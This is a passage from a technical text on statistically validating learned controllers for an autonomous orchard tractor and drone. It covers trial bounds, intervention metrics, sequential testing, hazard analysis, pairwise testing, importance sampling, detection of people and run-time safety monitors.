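Doubling the passes in the same six fields barely raises the effective number, which cannot exceed $6/0.3=20$ however many passes the tractor makes there. Spreading the original 120 passes over 24 fields costs more in transport but triples the effective number.

The calculation is rough because the formula describes the variance of an average, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures. If success rates vary between fields according to a beta distribution, a common model, the same 120 successes and $\rho$ give a bound of about 91 per cent. The engineers also have to get $\rho$ from another source, since a trial without failures contains no information about it.

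The engineers can avoid the problem by treating each field as a single trial. The tractor made 20 clean passes in each of the six fields, so they can say with 95 per cent confidence that it would do the same in more than about 61 per cent of fields. Its success rate per pass cannot be lower than that share. This bound holds for any $\rho$, as long as the engineers picked the fields at random, but it is low for a trial with 120 clean passes.

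For the same reason, the engineers need to spread the trial over many days.

### The orchard drone study

Wei and colleagues described their orchard drone trial in enough detail to apply these calculations to it. They trained the drone near Davis, California, in an orchard of young almond, walnut, plum, pistachio and peach trees, using six rows about 73 metres long. A pilot first recorded 23,557 demonstration frames. Three rounds of interventions added 5,193, 2,507 and 630, bringing the total to 31,887 frames, or about 35 minutes of flying. A larger set of 110,551 images, taken in the same rows in summer, autumn and winter, was used to train the part of the network that condenses each camera image into 256 numbers. Conventional controllers held the drone's height constant and its speed at 0.6 metres per second.

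The team trained two rival controllers in the same way. One applied linear regression to image features chosen by people, and the other was a compact neural network from an earlier drone project. To avoid favouritism, the team randomised the controllers' order and did not tell the pilot which one was flying.

After three rounds, the new controller's average intervention rate in the training rows was below 10 per cent, the lowest of the three controllers. Wei and colleagues tested the differences at a significance level of 10 per cent, which accepts a one-in-ten chance of finding a difference between two equally good controllers. In the final round, the comparison with the regression controller gave a p-value of 0.003, which is significant at any usual level. The comparison with the compact network gave 0.075, which is not significant at the customary 5 per cent level. Since the team ran six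 tests, a cautious reader would want a threshold even stricter than 5 per cent for each. The evidence that the new controller beat the compact network in the final round is therefore weak, although the differences in the two earlier rounds were clear.

The researchers then flew each fully trained controller ten times in two of the training rows and ten times in two unfamiliar rows of the same orchard, in varied weather and at different times of day. They measured the average distance flown before the pilot had to intervene. All the controllers flew shorter distances in the unfamiliar rows, and the new controller flew farthest in both settings. In the unfamiliar rows they also tried speeds of 0.8 and 1.0 metres per second, with four flights per controller at each speed, and interventions became more frequent. The new controller tended to fail where trees were missing on one side and at the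 end of a row, where it had little to steer by.

In late spring 2025, the team took the three controllers to a walnut orchard and an almond orchard that the drone had never visited. They flew three times in each of two rows per orchard. The rows were about twice as long as before, and the foliage was denser. The new controller completed one walnut row without help. In the almond orchard, where the rows were 4.6 metres apart instead of 6.1, all three controllers flew shorter distances, and branches sticking out into the row forced the pilot to take over from the new controller. It still flew farther than the other two in both orchards.

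That consistent lead is the strongest result. If three equally good controllers finished in random order in each setting, a particular one would come first in all four about once in 80 tries. But the researchers trained each controller only once, with one pilot, and retraining with a different random start can greatly change a policy's success, as happened with Cowling's robot arm. The result is therefore stronger evidence that this trained controller is better than the other two than that its training method is better.

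The flights are much weaker evidence of the drone's reliability. Even if all ten flights in the new rows had gone perfectly, the binomial lower bound on the chance of completing a row would be 74 per cent. With five flights in each of two rows and $\rho=0.3$, the effective number of flights is 4.5 and the bound falls to 52 per cent. The six flights in each later orchard would give 45 per cent on the same assumptions. A grower elsewhere might reasonably treat the whole 2025 test as two trials, one per orchard, and the drone needed help in the almond orchard.

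### What an intervention measures

When a supervisor takes over, no one finds out what the policy would have done next. If the supervisor grabs the controls 30 centimetres from a trunk, the tractor might have been about to hit the tree or correct its course.

The same policy can have very different intervention rates, depending on when the supervisor takes over. Suppose that over 10 kilometres of rows the policy would, unsupervised, come within 40 centimetres of a trunk 12 times, come within 20 centimetres three times and hit one tree. A supervisor who takes over at 40 centimetres will record about one intervention every 0.8 kilometres, while one who waits until 20 centimetres will record about one every 3.3 kilometres. Both rates are higher than the unsupervised collision rate of one per 10 kilometres.

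A supervisor's threshold for intervening can also change during a project. Wei and colleagues found that as the drone improved, the pilot found it harder to tell whether it would crash and tended to wait until the last moment to correct it. They stopped after three rounds, partly because these late corrections made poor training data. Part of the fall in the intervention rate between rounds may therefore have come from the pilot waiting longer to intervene. Hiding the controllers' identities protects comparisons within a round but cannot correct for changes in the pilot between rounds.

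Developers of self-driving cars analyse each takeover afterwards to try to work out whether the car would have crashed without it, as *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) describes. Their answer depends on a simulation or on somebody's judgement, either of which can be wrong.

An orchard team can reduce differences in when supervisors take over by having a rangefinder sound an alarm at a set distance from the nearest trunk as the signal to intervene. It can also rotate supervisors between policy versions, so that no version gets all the supervisors who wait longest. If the team logs the distance to the nearest trunk throughout each run, readers can check whether two supervisors took over at the same distance.

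Small counts give imprecise rates, even when the supervisor is perfectly consistent. Estimating a rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 events by Kalra and Paddock's formula. With only ten interventions, the true rate could be anywhere from half to almost twice the observed rate.

### Comparing two versions

Often a team only wants to know whether a retrained policy is better than the old one. The usual plan is to run each version 50 times and apply a significance test once. If the new version is ahead but the test is inconclusive, running 20 more and testing again raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. When two versions are equally good, a team that tests at the 5 per cent level five times, at equal intervals through the trial, will declare a difference about 14 per cent of the time.

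*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called STEP that lets a team check the results throughout a trial. The team chooses in advance the maximum number of runs and the total risk of a false verdict it will accept. STEP spreads that risk over the possible stopping points. Before the trial begins, software calculates which pairs of success counts would justify declaring a winner at each point without exceeding the accepted risk, even in the worst case, where the two versions are equally good. After each pair of runs, the team looks up the current counts and either declares a winner or continues.

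STEP needs few runs to detect a large difference. In a towel-folding test on a real robot, one version succeeded in 56 per cent of 50 runs and a longer-trained version in 92 per cent. STEP would have ended the comparison after 19 to 23 runs of each version, depending on the maximum number of runs chosen. The longer-trained version's error on held-out demonstrations was only 16 per cent lower, so the offline test gave little indication of how much the robot's performance would improve.

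Small differences take many more runs to detect. Snyder and colleagues also had a robot put a carrot on a plate. It succeeded in 68 per cent of 100 runs when other objects seldom cluttered the scene and in 59 per cent of 100 when they did so more often. STEP and the two other sequential tests were all inconclusive about whether the clutter mattered. If those were the true rates, detecting the difference would take about 500 runs in each condition. A comparison of two tractor policies would then need 1,000 rows, or 25 days at 40 rows a day, and the grass and foliage would change during that time.

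A STEP comparison that ends without a decision does not show that the two versions are equally good. STEP also works only with results scored as success or failure. It assumes independent runs, so 20 passes in the same field give misleading results, as they do with the binomial bound.

### Harm too rare to count

Scraped trunks and takeovers happen often enough to count, but a tractor should almost never drive at a person. For such failures, the natural measure is the rate per hour. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the upper bound

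$$\lambda_U=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

If a tractor runs for 300 hours without a dangerous failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate of dangerous failures is below one in 100 hours. Statisticians call this calculation, dividing three by the hours run, the rule of three.

Suppose the buyer wants no more than one dangerous failure per million hours. Supporting a claim that the policy meets this target takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or 30 years for 100 machines working 1,000 hours a year. A single dangerous failure raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours, or 47 years. Even a policy three times as safe as the target would have only a 37 per cent chance of completing the 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. The engineers also could not change the policy during the trial, since a retrained version would need its own test hours.

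Butler and Finelli made this argument about aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system met their target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, 10,000 copies running continuously would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure. They classed one failure per million hours, the tractor's target, as only moderate reliability.

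Butler and Finelli also examined two apparent ways around this problem. The first is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure rate had fallen roughly exponentially with each bug removed. Even if that trend continued, finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach the target would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found similar diminishing returns in a command-and-control system, because frequent faults show up early and the rare ones remain. After 40 failures and repairs, the system's total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times.

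Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, which only a long further run can rule out. This is a greater worry for a learned policy, because retraining a network to fix one failure can change its commands in every row of the field, whereas a programmer can often fix one line of code and leave the rest alone.

Redundancy doesn't reduce the testing needed either. If three separately written programs voted on each output and failed independently, each would need only moderate reliability. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that such joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single program is equally reliable.

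According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give only even odds on its lasting another 1,000. Kalra and Paddock applied similar arithmetic to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet of 100 would have to drive a total of 275 million miles without a fatality, which would take about 12.5 years at 25 miles an hour, day and night. To estimate their fatality rate to within 20 per cent, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

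Nobody has found a mistake in the arithmetic, but there are different views on what developers should do about it. One proposal is to use more machines. Earlier in 2016, Kalra pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could cover the distance in six weeks, and called widespread deployment the true test. By the same reasoning, 10,000 tractors would work 3 million hours in under four months, but the manufacturer would have to sell them first. If the true rate were one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, the fleet would have about 30 such failures before the evidence was complete.

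Another option is to count a more common event. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested measuring crashes rather than fatalities, because seat belts and airbags will still protect the occupants of driverless cars. About 1 million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year. This works only if the ratio of crashes to deaths is stable. There are decades of such data for cars but none for tractors with learned controllers, and seat belts and airbags don't protect a person kneeling in an orchard row. Counting contacts with tree trunks also reveals little about the risk to people, since a policy may recognise trunks well but fail to recognise somebody crouching.

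The policy also doesn't have to meet the whole target alone. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing cannot bound the failure rate of avionics software tightly enough, but questions whether the software has to be that reliable. If a pressure-sensitive bumper stops the tractor harmlessly in 99 of every 100 dangerous failures, the policy's own rate only has to be below one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, and 100 machines could provide evidence for that in under four months. This assumes the bumper works as well when the policy fails as it does at other times. On wet ground, a tractor may both misjudge the row and take longer to stop. Butler and Finelli raise the same objection to redundancy.

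Faster testing helps when a system receives inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach the aircraft target. A steering policy already receives ten images a second, so it gains nothing unless a simulator runs much faster than real time. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test set-up is right, and for an orchard simulator that doubt is large.

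Engineers still disagree about what the 1993 papers rule out. In *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, Jones (2025) challenged a correspondent who thought Littlewood and Strigini had ruled out statistical evidence for all but the least demanding safety functions. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that they had shown how much failure-free operation each claim needs and left readers to judge whether that much was feasible. They said they had never set a numerical limit. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that where they can, merely following a standard may mean missing chances to reduce risk.

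For the tractor, a field trial can support only a modest claim. Ten machines working 300 hours each in a season provide 3,000 hours. If none has a dangerous failure, the bound is one per 1,000 hours, which is a thousand times weaker than the target. A manufacturer that advertises one per million hours needs evidence from outside the trial to cover the difference. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses supporting such figures are "so often wrong". Ladkin (2005) advises simply giving up very low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate.

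## Finding and covering rare conditions

To test a policy against rare dangers, such as a person lying in the grass, engineers work backwards from possible accidents to the conditions that could cause them. They then create those conditions in a simulator or a real field.

### From an accident to its conditions

Older hazard analysis methods focus mostly on parts that could break. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also covers accidents in which every part works but a command is wrong for the situation. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical instructions. Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of everything that gives or receives commands, look for commands that could be unsafe, and work out how each might come about.

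For a remotely controlled work machine, the University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* lists only two losses, injury to people and damage to equipment. One of the hazards is that the machine doesn't keep a safe distance from people on the site.

Suppose the mowing tractor's policy commands speed as well as steering, and somebody has collapsed in tall grass in its row. The operating domain allows nobody there except a trained supervisor, but a written rule can't keep people out of an orchard, so the analysis has to include this case. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the handbook's four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the tractor, they might be:

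| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| It never comes | The policy does not brake for the person |
| It causes harm itself | The policy swerves on a wet slope and the tractor slides into the person |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The policy brakes with only a metre left |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The tractor stops, then sets off again when dust hides the person |

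The analysts then look for causes. The policy might brake late because tall grass hides most of the person, low sun washes out the image or dust blurs it. On a wet slope, the tractor also needs more room to stop. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers poor performance like this, which occurs without any fault, and uses the term "triggering condition" for a circumstance that can cause it.

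*Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* (2024) explains that a laser scanner on a farm machine can meet every requirement about internal faults and still stop the machine for dust or vegetation. Dust can also hide a person's shape from a camera. Making a sensor more sensitive usually causes more needless stops, so testers have to count those as well as missed people.

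The engineers also have to decide whether each triggering condition belongs to the operating domain. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) borrows two conventions from road vehicles. In a restrictive description, anything not listed is outside the domain, and in a permissive one it is inside. The mowing tractor's domain description does not mention dust. If the description is restrictive, the tractor must stop work when a lorry raises dust on the farm track. If it is permissive, the engineers have to test the tractor in dust.

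Felske and colleagues expect the first description to have gaps like this one, so they check it against test scenarios and revise it until it stops changing. They also include the farm work in the description because it changes the field. For example, grass that could hide a person on the tractor's first pass is short by the second.

### Counting the combinations

For testing, the engineers give each triggering condition a few levels. The person can be standing, lying in short grass or lying in tall grass. The sky can be overcast, or it can be clear with the sun either high or low and straight ahead. There can be no dust, light dust or thick dust, and the ground can be flat and dry, sloping and dry, or sloping and wet. These four conditions, with three levels each, make $3^4=81$ combinations, and ten such conditions would make 59,049. Some combinations are unlikely but possible. For example,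 a passing lorry may raise dust while a shaded slope is wet with dew.

Testing each condition separately is not enough, because a failure may occur only when several conditions combine. At 5 kilometres an hour, a tractor that takes half a second to react travels 0.7 metres before it brakes. On a 10 per cent downhill slope, braking takes another 0.2 metres on dry grass with a friction coefficient of 0.6, and 1 metre on wet grass with a coefficient of 0.2. The tractor therefore needs 0.9 metres to stop on dry grass and 1.7 metres on wet grass.

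Suppose the policy responds to a person lying in tall grass from 4 metres away, and low sun and thick dust each shorten that distance by 1.2 metres. With both, the policy responds at 1.6 metres, which is enough to stop on dry ground but not on a wet slope. With only one, it responds at 2.8 metres, which is enough even on a wet slope. The tractor therefore hits the person only when tall grass, low sun, thick dust and a wet slope occur together.

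Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of levels occurs in at least one of them. The four parameters form six pairs, each with nine combinations of levels, so there are 54 pairs of levels to cover. One test covers six, so at least nine tests are necessary, and these nine are sufficient:

| Test | Person | Sun | Dust | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing | Overcast | None | Flat, dry |
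| 2 | Standing | High | Light | Sloping, wet |
| 3 | Standing | Low, ahead | Thick | Sloping, dry |
| 4 | Lying, short grass | Overcast | Light | Sloping, dry |
| 5 | Lying, short grass | High | Thick | Flat, dry |
| 6 | Lying, short grass | Low, ahead | None | Sloping, wet |
| 7 | Lying, tall grass | Overcast | Thick | Sloping, wet |
| 8 | Lying, tall grass | High | None | Sloping, dry |
| 9 | Lying, tall grass | Low, ahead | Light | Flat, dry |

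The saving grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with three levels each need only about 15 tests. But the tractor in the example would pass all nine tests above, since none of them combines the four conditions that cause the collision. The nine tests also cover only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three levels. The engineers should therefore add a test for any combination identified in the hazard analysis, which here means a tenth test.

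Testing a combination once gives little evidence of how reliably the tractor handles it. Showing a success rate of at least 95 per cent takes 59 failure-free runs per combination, or 531 runs for the nine tests and 4,779 for all 81 combinations.

### A stunt controller outside its training conditions

In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) similarly derived test conditions from hazards. They tested G-Maneuver, a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives on forwards. G-Maneuver controls a road vehicle and was not trained by imitation. Instead, its developers used language-model agents that adjusted the timing of the commands after each simulated attempt. The study is still relevant because it varied conditions that had stayed fixed during training.

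The reported success rate was 90.11 per cent, on dry asphalt and from a single starting state. Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran 1,152 trials in the driving simulator CARLA, varying the weather and the wait between placing the car in the scene and starting the manoeuvre. They also varied two of the controller's settings: the reverse speed at which it starts to turn and the heading at which it begins to counter-steer. To check the set-up, they changed the time of day and how long each run continued afterwards, neither of which should affect the outcome.

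A trial was accepted if the car turned 180 degrees, within a margin of 10, and was barely rotating or sliding during the last half-second. The car completed the turn in 215 of the 1,152 trials, but in 20 of those it was still rotating or sliding too much, which left 195 accepted trials, or 16.9 per cent of the total.

This figure is a share of the test grid, not an estimate of how often the manoeuvre would work on a road. A quarter of the trials started half a second after the car appeared in the scene, and all of these failed, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. Excluding them raises the acceptance rate to 22.6 per cent. Six of the 12 combinations of controller settings also never worked. With the best combination, 54 of 96 trials succeeded, or 54 of 72 (75 per cent) without the half-second starts. Unsuitable settings and one artificial starting condition therefore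 account for much of the drop from 90 per cent.

The trials were also less varied than their number suggests. The time of day and the length of the run made almost no difference, so the trials effectively covered 192 different conditions, six times each. Fog had the lowest acceptance rate, at 4.9 per cent, but the cars in those trials were already rolling at the start, so fog may not have caused the low rate.

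The strongest result is that settings interact. Delaying the counter-steer helped when the car reversed at 10 metres per second, but at 6 it prevented the car from completing the turn. An engineer who varied one setting at a time, and so tested the delay at only one speed, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

The success criterion also affected which settings ranked best. The test software's built-in score accepted any final heading within 25 degrees of 180, even if the car kept rotating after the controller had finished. The highest success rate, 54.2 per cent, went to a pair of settings with which the controller never completed the turn. The car typically turned about 158 degrees under control and coasted the rest of the way. A tractor test that checks only whether the machine reaches the end of the row could rank policies just as badly.

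Chandra Shekar and colleagues then performed two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper, at about 6 metres per second in an open car park.

| Quantity | First real turn | Second real turn | Average of accepted simulated turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading change | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak rotation speed | 40.0°/s | 127.8°/s | 150.0°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.55 m/s² | 4.88 m/s² | 17.03 m/s² |
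| Peak roll | 2.63° | 1.94° | 0.25° |

They conclude that heading change and sideslip (the angle between the direction a car points and the direction it travels) match between simulation and reality, and that rotation speed also matches after a correction for the real car's lower speed. Sideways force and roll do not match. A car that accelerates harder sideways should roll more, but the simulated car had several times the real car's sideways acceleration and only about a tenth of its roll. Some simulated forces were greater than any tyre could produce on asphalt.

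The mismatches are more convincing than the matches. Simulated turns were accepted only if they were within 10 degrees of 180, so any successful real turn would agree with them. The researchers also calculated the real sideslip from the car's heading, assuming that its direction of travel stayed constant, so any half-turn would give a peak close to 90 degrees. Two successes in two attempts also give a lower bound of only 22 per cent on the real success rate.

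### Searching for failures

With more parameters, even a simulator cannot run the full grid, so engineers use an adaptive search, where earlier results determine the next test. Chandra Shekar and colleagues started with the extreme values of each parameter. Wherever one point passed and another on the same line failed, they tested the point halfway between them and repeated this until they located the boundary. They then tried points in the middle of the grid and traced the edges of every region where the controller worked. If a tractor stops for a person when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon but not at 5 degrees, the same method would next test 25 degrees.

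On the recorded J-turn results, the search found 181 of the 195 successes using 631 of the 1,152 trials. It missed two small regions where the controller occasionally worked. The 631 trials included every level of every parameter, so a coverage score that counts levels was 100 per cent. The researchers knew about the missed regions only because they had already run the whole grid, which a team using the search to save time would not have done.

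For a tractor policy that usually works, the small isolated regions would be failures instead of successes, and the search could miss them for the same reason.

Engineers can search more efficiently if they record a margin as well as a pass or fail. In the nine pairwise tests, the margin could be the distance between the tractor and the person after the tractor stops. Test 7, with tall grass, thick dust and a wet slope, has the smallest margin, 1.1 metres. A search program would change that test's conditions one at a time and find the collision when it lowered the sun. This works less well if the policy fails abruptly. For instance, the margin may not shrink before a policy misclassifies a person in a brown coat as a log.

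Because such a search looks for conditions that cause collisions, the share of simulated runs that fail cannot be used as the failure rate in the field. If 40 of 500 runs end in a collision, the tractor will not necessarily collide in 8 per cent of real rows.

### From simulated failures to a failure rate

Importance sampling corrects for this deliberate choice of difficult conditions. The engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

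$$\hat P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $\hat P$ is the estimated failure probability, $N$ is the number of simulated runs, and $x_i$ is the conditions in run $i$. The indicator $I_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. The probability of conditions $x_i$ is $p(x_i)$ in the operating domain and $q(x_i)$ in the simulated sample. The estimate is right on average for the simulated tractor, as long as $q$ is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

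Suppose the sun is low and straight ahead in 5 per cent of rows and dust is thick in 2 per cent. If the two are independent, they occur together in 0.1 per cent of rows. In simulation, the tractor scrapes a trunk in 20 per cent of the rows with both low sun and thick dust and never in any other row, so its overall failure rate is one in 5,000 rows. Estimating that rate by ordinary random sampling, with a standard error of 10 per cent of the rate, would take about 500,000 simulated rows.

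Suppose the engineers include both conditions in half the simulated rows. Each failure in those rows gets a weight of $0.001/0.5=0.002$. In 1,000 simulated rows they would expect about 100 failures, which gives an estimate of $100\times0.002/1000$, or one in 5,000 again. They would need only about 900 simulated rows for the same precision.

The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. A single failure among the 500 ordinary rows would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to one in 455. If the tractor occasionally failed in ordinary rows, the estimate would therefore depend heavily on whether the sample included one of those failures.

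The estimate also depends on the assumed frequencies $p(x)$, which cannot be checked in the simulator. Low sun and dust are unlikely to be independent, since dry summer evenings often bring both. If half of all dusty rows also have low sun, the two occur together in 1 per cent of rows instead of 0.1 per cent. The true failure rate is then one in 500, but the calculation would still give one in 5,000 with a small standard error.

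Engineers can do little more than guess how often a machine will encounter a person lying in tall grass. If they assume one case in a million rows and the true figure is one in 100,000, the estimated rate of such accidents will be ten times too low. Errors in the simulator, such as unrealistic dust or braking, add further uncertainty.

### Encounters that nobody has listed

So far, the engineers have had to think of a condition before they could test it. They can use a log of unusual encounters to estimate how much they have overlooked. Suppose the tractor's supervisors record 60 such encounters, including a hose across the row, a sleeping dog and a fallen prop. They sort the encounters by kind and find that 18 kinds appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate is that $18/60$, or about 30 per cent, of future unusual encounters will be of a kind not yet in the log. Alan Turing devised the method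 for wartime codebreaking, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

To see why it works, take one encounter out of the log and ask whether the other 59 include one of the same kind. They don't if its kind appears only once, which is true for 18 of the 60. More formally, if $p_j$ is the probability that an encounter is of kind $j$ and $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in $n$ encounters, then

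$$\frac{E[N_1]}{n}=\sum_j p_j\,(1-p_j)^{n-1}$$

The right-hand side is the probability that an encounter's kind is absent from $n-1$ others.

With only 60 encounters, the estimate is rough. If eight kinds appeared exactly twice, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95 per cent interval of about 13 to 47 per cent. The estimate is still useful for planning. If the tractor has one unusual encounter every five hours, a 30 per cent share means it will meet a kind not in the log about once every 17 hours.

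The method assumes that encounters are independent, that the probability of each kind stays the same, and that people sort encounters consistently. If one supervisor writes "dog" where another writes "brown dog" or "black dog", the second will have more kinds that appear only once, and therefore a higher estimate.

Repeated encounters with the same object violate the independence assumption. Suppose 12 of the 60 entries concern one trailer that stood in the orchard for a week. If the supervisors count those entries as one encounter, the log has 49 encounters, 19 of them of a kind seen only once, and the estimate rises to 39 per cent.

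A log from a single season also breaks the assumption that the probabilities stay the same. Between April and June, the tractor might never meet a picker's ladder, a full fruit bin or somebody resting under a tree at harvest, so the spring log doesn't indicate how common these will be in September. To check how badly this affects the estimate, a team can use the spring log to predict the share of new kinds in summer, then compare the prediction with the summer log. Even a full year's log covers only one harvest, with one set of workers.

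The Good–Turing estimate also says nothing about danger. A new kind of encounter could be a plastic bag or a child.

### Staging people and animals

By the early 2010s, autonomous tractors had driven more than 2,400 kilometres in a citrus orchard, and NREC's *Human Detection and Tracking in Agriculture* named detecting people hidden by branches and weeds, or lying on the ground, as a key limiting factor. Researchers stage such cases instead of waiting for them to occur, but they can't safely ask a person to lie in front of a moving tractor.

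ARRNet's *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure* (2025), written for agricultural robots, reduces the danger of testing with people by keeping the robot still. The robot must first pass an offline detection test. Testers then place standing dummies, dummies on trolleys, real adults and other obstacles within range of its sensors, and record whether it signals a detection. They vary the distance, angle, light and clothing, and may partly hide the person. The detection rate is the number of successful detections divided by the number of trials.

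The procedure would not reveal the tractor's collision in tall grass. It requires firm, dry ground and does not include a person lying down. Camera systems are tested in light of 100 to 1,000 lux, whereas direct sunlight can exceed 50,000 lux. Testers record false detections but do not count them against the detection rate, so a robot that signalled constantly would score 100 per cent.

Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022), in *REDA*, tested sensors in a greater range of weather. Their outdoor rig moved a child-sized dummy through each sensor's detection zone every three hours, day and night, with extra runs in rain or fog. Eight manufacturers supplied 15 detection systems. Every six milliseconds, the rig recorded the dummy's position and whether the sensor reported an object, so the researchers could map missed and false detections. The outdoor setting also exposed the sensors to natural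 combinations of weather conditions, which a climate chamber usually doesn't do.

However, a fixed rig covers only one site. *Mobile Ground-Truth 3D Detection Environment for Agricultural Robot Field Testing* (2025) lists conditions that a similar rail-mounted rig cannot reproduce well, including the vibration of a working machine, the dust it raises and the variety of fields and crops. The paper presents portable lidar stations that track a machine and the objects around it in any field. In a trial, they followed a robot over 2.6 hectares at up to 20 kilometres an hour. Such stations would let testers measure how far from a dummy a real tractor stops.

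John Deere hired actors of different shapes, sizes and races to pose for training images, according to Fierce Electronics' *John Deere posed actors in fields to train AI for self-driving tractors*, which describes work up to about 2022. They took up various poses in different crops, in shadow and bright sun, and in front of trees and fences. Deere's whole collection had grown from 50,000 to 250 million images in five years, mostly from customers' tractors. The article gives no detection rate. To measure one with posed actors, Deere would have to keep some actors and fields out of training, for the same reasons that engineers hold out whole orchards.

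Animals are harder to stage because they can't be told to hold a pose. Aumovio's *Agricultural dataset* includes scenarios for detecting animals and people, but the company's description includes no detection results. A young deer lying still in tall grass is a particularly difficult case for a mower, and testers would probably have to use a dummy.

Recent detection results look good for people who are easy to see. In *Multimodal Feature Representation Mechanism for 3D Detection of Agricultural Obstacles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mounted cameras and a lidar on a tractor and drove it along a road, over untilled soil and through a wheat field. Their detector found nearly 95 per cent of the people in the test images, and nearly 95 per cent of its reports of people were correct. A person returned 181 lidar points on average, compared with 5,849 for a harvester.

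The test set had only 101 frames and 335 labelled objects. If people made up the same share of these as of the whole recording, there were about 70 of them, and the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 86 to 99 per cent, even if the sightings were independent. They were not, because the labelled frames came from one research station and were about a second apart, in which time the tractor travelled only a metre. The researchers kept artificially altered copies of images out of the test set but do not describe separating training and test frames by day or place.

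They also report a combined score of 81.63 per cent for obstacles "completely unknown" to the detector, meaning that it had no training examples from the field. But the detector had already trained on KITTI, a collection of road scenes with labelled pedestrians, so people were not new to it, although tractors and harvesters may have been. The people in the field recordings were walking, so the results do not show how well the detector finds someone lying down.

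Hidden and distant people remain difficult to detect. *Enhancing Instance Segmentation in Agriculture*, from 2025, warns that a detector working from single images can miss people behind machinery or crops, and that someone at the far edge of a field may occupy fewer than 10 by 10 pixels. It suggests using video so that software can keep tracking a person who disappears behind an obstacle. Tracking would not help with someone already lying in the grass when the tractor entered the row.

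Other sensors may help more. In the older experiments covered by *Sensing Technology Survey for Obstacle Detection in Vegetation*, thermal cameras detected people and mannequins hidden in vegetation, while ordinary and stereo cameras did worse with hidden objects than with ones that stuck out. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* describes using lidar to detect the reflective strips on high-visibility clothing. This works only if the person is wearing such clothing and grass doesn't cover the strips.

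## Limits and monitors around the policy

Engineers cannot find every rare condition, so they also restrict what the policy can do when the tractor meets one they missed. They put simpler components, which they can check by ordinary means, between the policy and the machine. Some limit speed, steering or hydraulic force. A geofence is a mapped boundary that the machine may not cross, and an independent obstacle stop halts the machine when a laser scanner or bumper detects something in the way. If none of the policy's options is acceptable, a simpler controller takes over. Engineers call this approach run-time assurance.

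An early version was the Simplex architecture. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as pairing a high-performance controller with a verified one that takes over when safety is threatened. The verified controller can be much less capable because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, it only has to keep the machine safe or bring it back to safety. The mowing tractor's backup, for example, only has to stop the tractor.

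A checker between the policy and the controls is attractive because engineers could retrain the policy without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets out when this is justified. The policy must reach the brakes and steering only through the checker, the checker must not permit an unsafe command, and the fallback must work from any state the checker allows. A bad policy then makes the tractor stop more often without making it more dangerous. This covers only the dangers that engineers have written into the limits, so a geofence around an orchard won't keep the tractor from hitting the trees inside it.

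### One control cycle

Suppose the mowing tractor is rolling down a wet slope at 4 kilometres an hour, with its wheels turned 3 degrees left. The geofence, which runs along a ditch, is 1.2 metres ahead. The policy takes the latest image and outputs a speed of 5 kilometres an hour and a steering angle of 12 degrees left.

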